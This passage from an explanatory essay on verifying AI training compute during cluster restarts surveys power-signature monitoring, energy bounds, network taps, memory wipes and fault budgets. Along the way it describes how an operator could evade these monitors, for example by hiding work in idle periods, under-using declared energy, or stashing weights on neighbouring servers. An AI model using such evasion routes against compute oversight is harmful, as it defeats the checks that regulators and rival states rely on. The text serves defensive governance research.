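Diagnostics would be the hardest to record, because some are small training runs. If the reference includes them, the monitor will probably accept similar hidden training. The verifier could reduce this risk by using that reference only for the servers under test and during the declared minutes.

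The recordings also go out of date. References that Kimpson made from a few minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same session and 29% of the same work on other days. Operators often change their code, and a replacement server may need its own recordings. Kimpson used only one H200, so nobody knows yet whether a signature from one is valid for another.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If every GPU in a 16,384-GPU job had the false-alarm rate that Kimpson measured at idle, an 18.6-minute interruption would produce about 600 false alarms. The verifier could respond only when several GPUs in the same server raise an alarm together, because a hidden job would usually occupy all eight GPUs in a server. But this wouldn't filter out false alarms that occur on every GPU at once, which the start of a new stage might cause.

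### How much computation the power use allows

The signature check ignores how large the current is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask instead how much hidden work a power reading leaves room for. They divide the energy a machine uses into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

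The verifier sees only the total, so an operator can make the declared operations use less energy than the verifier assumes, for instance by choosing a different number format or voltage, and use the energy saved for hidden ones. On A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, so the meter alone excluded almost nothing. The limit fell to 0.059 times that amount when the verifier had much more information, including a re-run of the declared work.

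In this model, declared work provides the cover for hidden work. If the GPU is supposed to be idle, there is no declared work, and the limit becomes

hidden operations ≤ uncertainty in the overhead energy / lowest energy per hidden operation

Kimpson and colleagues don't apply this to restarts, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an idle GPU may draw from 70 to 100 watts, and a hidden operation uses at least one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule). Over ten minutes, the 30-watt uncertainty amounts to 18,000 joules, enough for 1.8×10^16 operations. That is about 7.5% of what the GPU could do in ten minutes of training. A meter should therefore be much more informative during declared idling than during training, though intensive diagnostics would again make hidden operations harder to detect.

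The coil in the signature test couldn't measure this because it responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 per second and misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. The verifier would need a second sensor for steady power, which would also help distinguish an idle GPU from one that is switched off.

### Recording network traffic

Cankaya's MIRI paper describes monitoring the network with a tap that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes it in groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier. The prover sees the same hashes and stores the traffic, along with a manifest of what each stretch of hashes represents. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers. These computers compare the traffic with the hashes, repeat the computation and release only a verdict.

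A tap isn't part of the training job, so its hashes should keep arriving while the job is down. If they stop, the crash doesn't explain why. To hide interference, a prover would have to either make the tap produce false hashes that still pass later challenges or block genuine hashes on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the tap could sign a running summary of everything it has sent, which would expose any missing hashes.

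The network may be quiet for minutes during a restart, so the tap should send a signed message even when there is no traffic. Otherwise, a quiet network will look like a broken tap. The verifier might also be unable to tell exactly when a one-minute restart began and ended. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data, and the prover may forward the hashes in batches or after random delays.

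Cankaya prefers to tap the links that connect servers to the outside, because the internal networks carry far more data. For training, the monitored area may have to be the whole cluster. During a restart, a tap at its edge would record the operator's commands and any new code that came in. It would not record a hidden job whose program, data and starting weights were already inside the cluster.

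The edge tap instead makes it harder to use the results of undisclosed work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, with the goal of preventing a prover from secretly sending those results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design in which all traffic passes through a device the verifier owns, and random challenges limit the amount of outgoing data that permitted computation can't explain.

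Limiting outgoing data works best against large results. Cankaya thinks that verifiers could realistically keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or signals on power lines, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, the 810 GB of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 205 years to send. A 100 MB set of fine-tuning changes would take nine days, and a page of text less than half a minute. The prover might also send hidden results out openly by resuming the declared run from weights altered during the restart, which the checks on that run would have to catch.

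Taps on the internal networks would capture much more. An honest restart should produce a recognizable sequence in which the exchange of gradients stops, the machines reconnect and the checkpoint loads. Hidden training across many servers would stand out. But these links are so fast that Cankaya expects taps to record only random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is still investigating whether simple optical splitters work at such speeds. A hidden job that fits on the GPUs of one server might never use these links, so the verifier would still need current sensors.

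### Wiping the memory

A hidden job that continues over several restarts has to keep its weights somewhere in between. The verifier can destroy them by making the operator overwrite all the memory. Cankaya links to Amodo Design's first experiments with this, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*.

The verifier sends the machine a random seed, which the machine uses to calculate numbers that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate a missing number or fetch it from another device. Recalculating a number takes many steps because each one is a hash that depends on others. In the test, the limit was one millisecond, enough for the processor to calculate 40,900 hashes, while replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536. A machine that keeps answering correctly must have filled nearly all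 its memory with the numbers, leaving little room for anything else.

A wipe at the start of a restart removes any undeclared model already in memory, so hidden work has to begin by loading or building one. A wipe just before the declared job reloads removes whatever the hidden work has produced. The wipes don't show what the GPUs computed in between, but they make hidden work less useful if its results can't leave the cluster.

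The operator has to wipe everything at once, or the prover could move the data to a disk, a neighbouring server or a network switch and copy it back afterwards. But the checkpoint has to survive, so it would need separate storage, and the verifier would have to check its hash before the machines loaded it. That rules out ByteRobust's fast recovery method, which keeps checkpoint copies in other servers. samdorey leaves open what data centre design would allow the storage to be separate. Engineers would also have to save their crash logs before the wipe.

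The first complete demonstration was on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. It wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. After further tests on H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that one tray of GB200 GPUs would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. These early figures are scaled up from smaller tests, and the post includes a correction to its original calculation.

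An extra 43 minutes for each of the 419 unexpected Llama 3 interruptions would add 300 hours, or 23% of the 54 days. The interruptions themselves took at most 130 hours. Wiping individual servers before they join the job would be more practical. Wiping the disks of a spare or repaired server can take a day without holding up training, and the verifier can disconnect the server from other machines so that data can't be hidden on them.

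Cankaya also describes a memory challenge that leaves the contents in place, in which the verifier asks a machine for random pieces of the data it claims to hold. During a restart, a healthy GPU could use this to prove that its memory was still full of the declared training state. Data fetched from a copy on a neighbouring server would arrive one or two microseconds later, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can detect this difference over a network.

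### Trust in chips and trust in sensors

Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building complex processors that two rival states could both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His own design still uses processors, but each side trusts only its own and compares their outputs. The parts that both sides must inspect are as simple as two strands of glass fused together.

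Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, see a role for an outside probe because the operator could forge the GPU's own telemetry. On-chip evidence, however, costs little to install and gives more detail. An attestation report identifies firmware and software, while an alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Telemetry covers power, temperature, clock speed and data traffic without slowing the GPU. The probe provides one signal, and somebody has to install it and probably monitor it on site.

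Telemetry's greater variety of signals doesn't necessarily make it better at finding hidden training. In both kinds of test, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates with ordinary use of a model. Rahman and Tajdari, using telemetry, detected it 42.6% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp, who sampled the current of one H200 ten million times a second, detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update. The experiments used different hardware and recording times, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

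The cost argument is strongest for evidence that existing chips already provide, because a verifier can request 16,384 attestation reports without fitting 16,384 probes. But manufacturers would first have to design and build a chip that could also prove what it had computed, which Cankaya expects to take years. He wants outside monitors to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has equipped a large cluster to test these targets.

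A regulator and a domestic company may both trust NVIDIA, and on-chip evidence is a sensible start for them. Rival governments have less reason to trust NVIDIA, so Cankaya's objection is stronger for them. In both cases, restarts are a reason to use outside sensors, because even a trustworthy chip can't report while it has no power.

### Telling faults from cheating

Outside monitoring produces its own faults, and Cankaya proposes a different response for each. A prover who can't supply the traffic behind a hash fails the challenge. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration, undeclared work or a technical problem, so the two sides investigate. If the auditing computers disagree, they release no verdict, and the disagreement is a reason to investigate.

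A dishonest verifier could exploit these disagreements by making its own computer fail on purpose, since each failure could reveal one bit of the prover's secrets. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a fault budget, a rate of failures they will treat as normal before becoming suspicious. He doesn't suggest a number, and the budget covers faults in the auditing process, not crashes of the training cluster.

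An agreement could extend the idea to unexplained alarms during restarts, but it should set a budget in chip-hours rather than simply count the alarms. Ten unexplained alarms of ten minutes each could hide about 1.9×10^19 FLOP on one eight-GPU server and 3.9×10^22 FLOP across 16,384 GPUs. A prover may also deliberately use the whole budget, so it has to be small enough that the verifier could accept that outcome.

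Evidence from several monitors can settle some cases without using the budget. Suppose the current on one server looks like training for five minutes during a restart, and the operator says the server was running a diagnostic test. The verifier can ask for the test program and its inputs, re-run them in the auditing environment, and compare the output's hash with the one the operator sent at the time. If the hashes match, the verifier can also check whether the test should have taken five minutes or only one. If they don't, the verifier might examine the server's logs and then physically inspect the server. Cankaya leaves the rules for such an investigation open because he considers them partly a political question.
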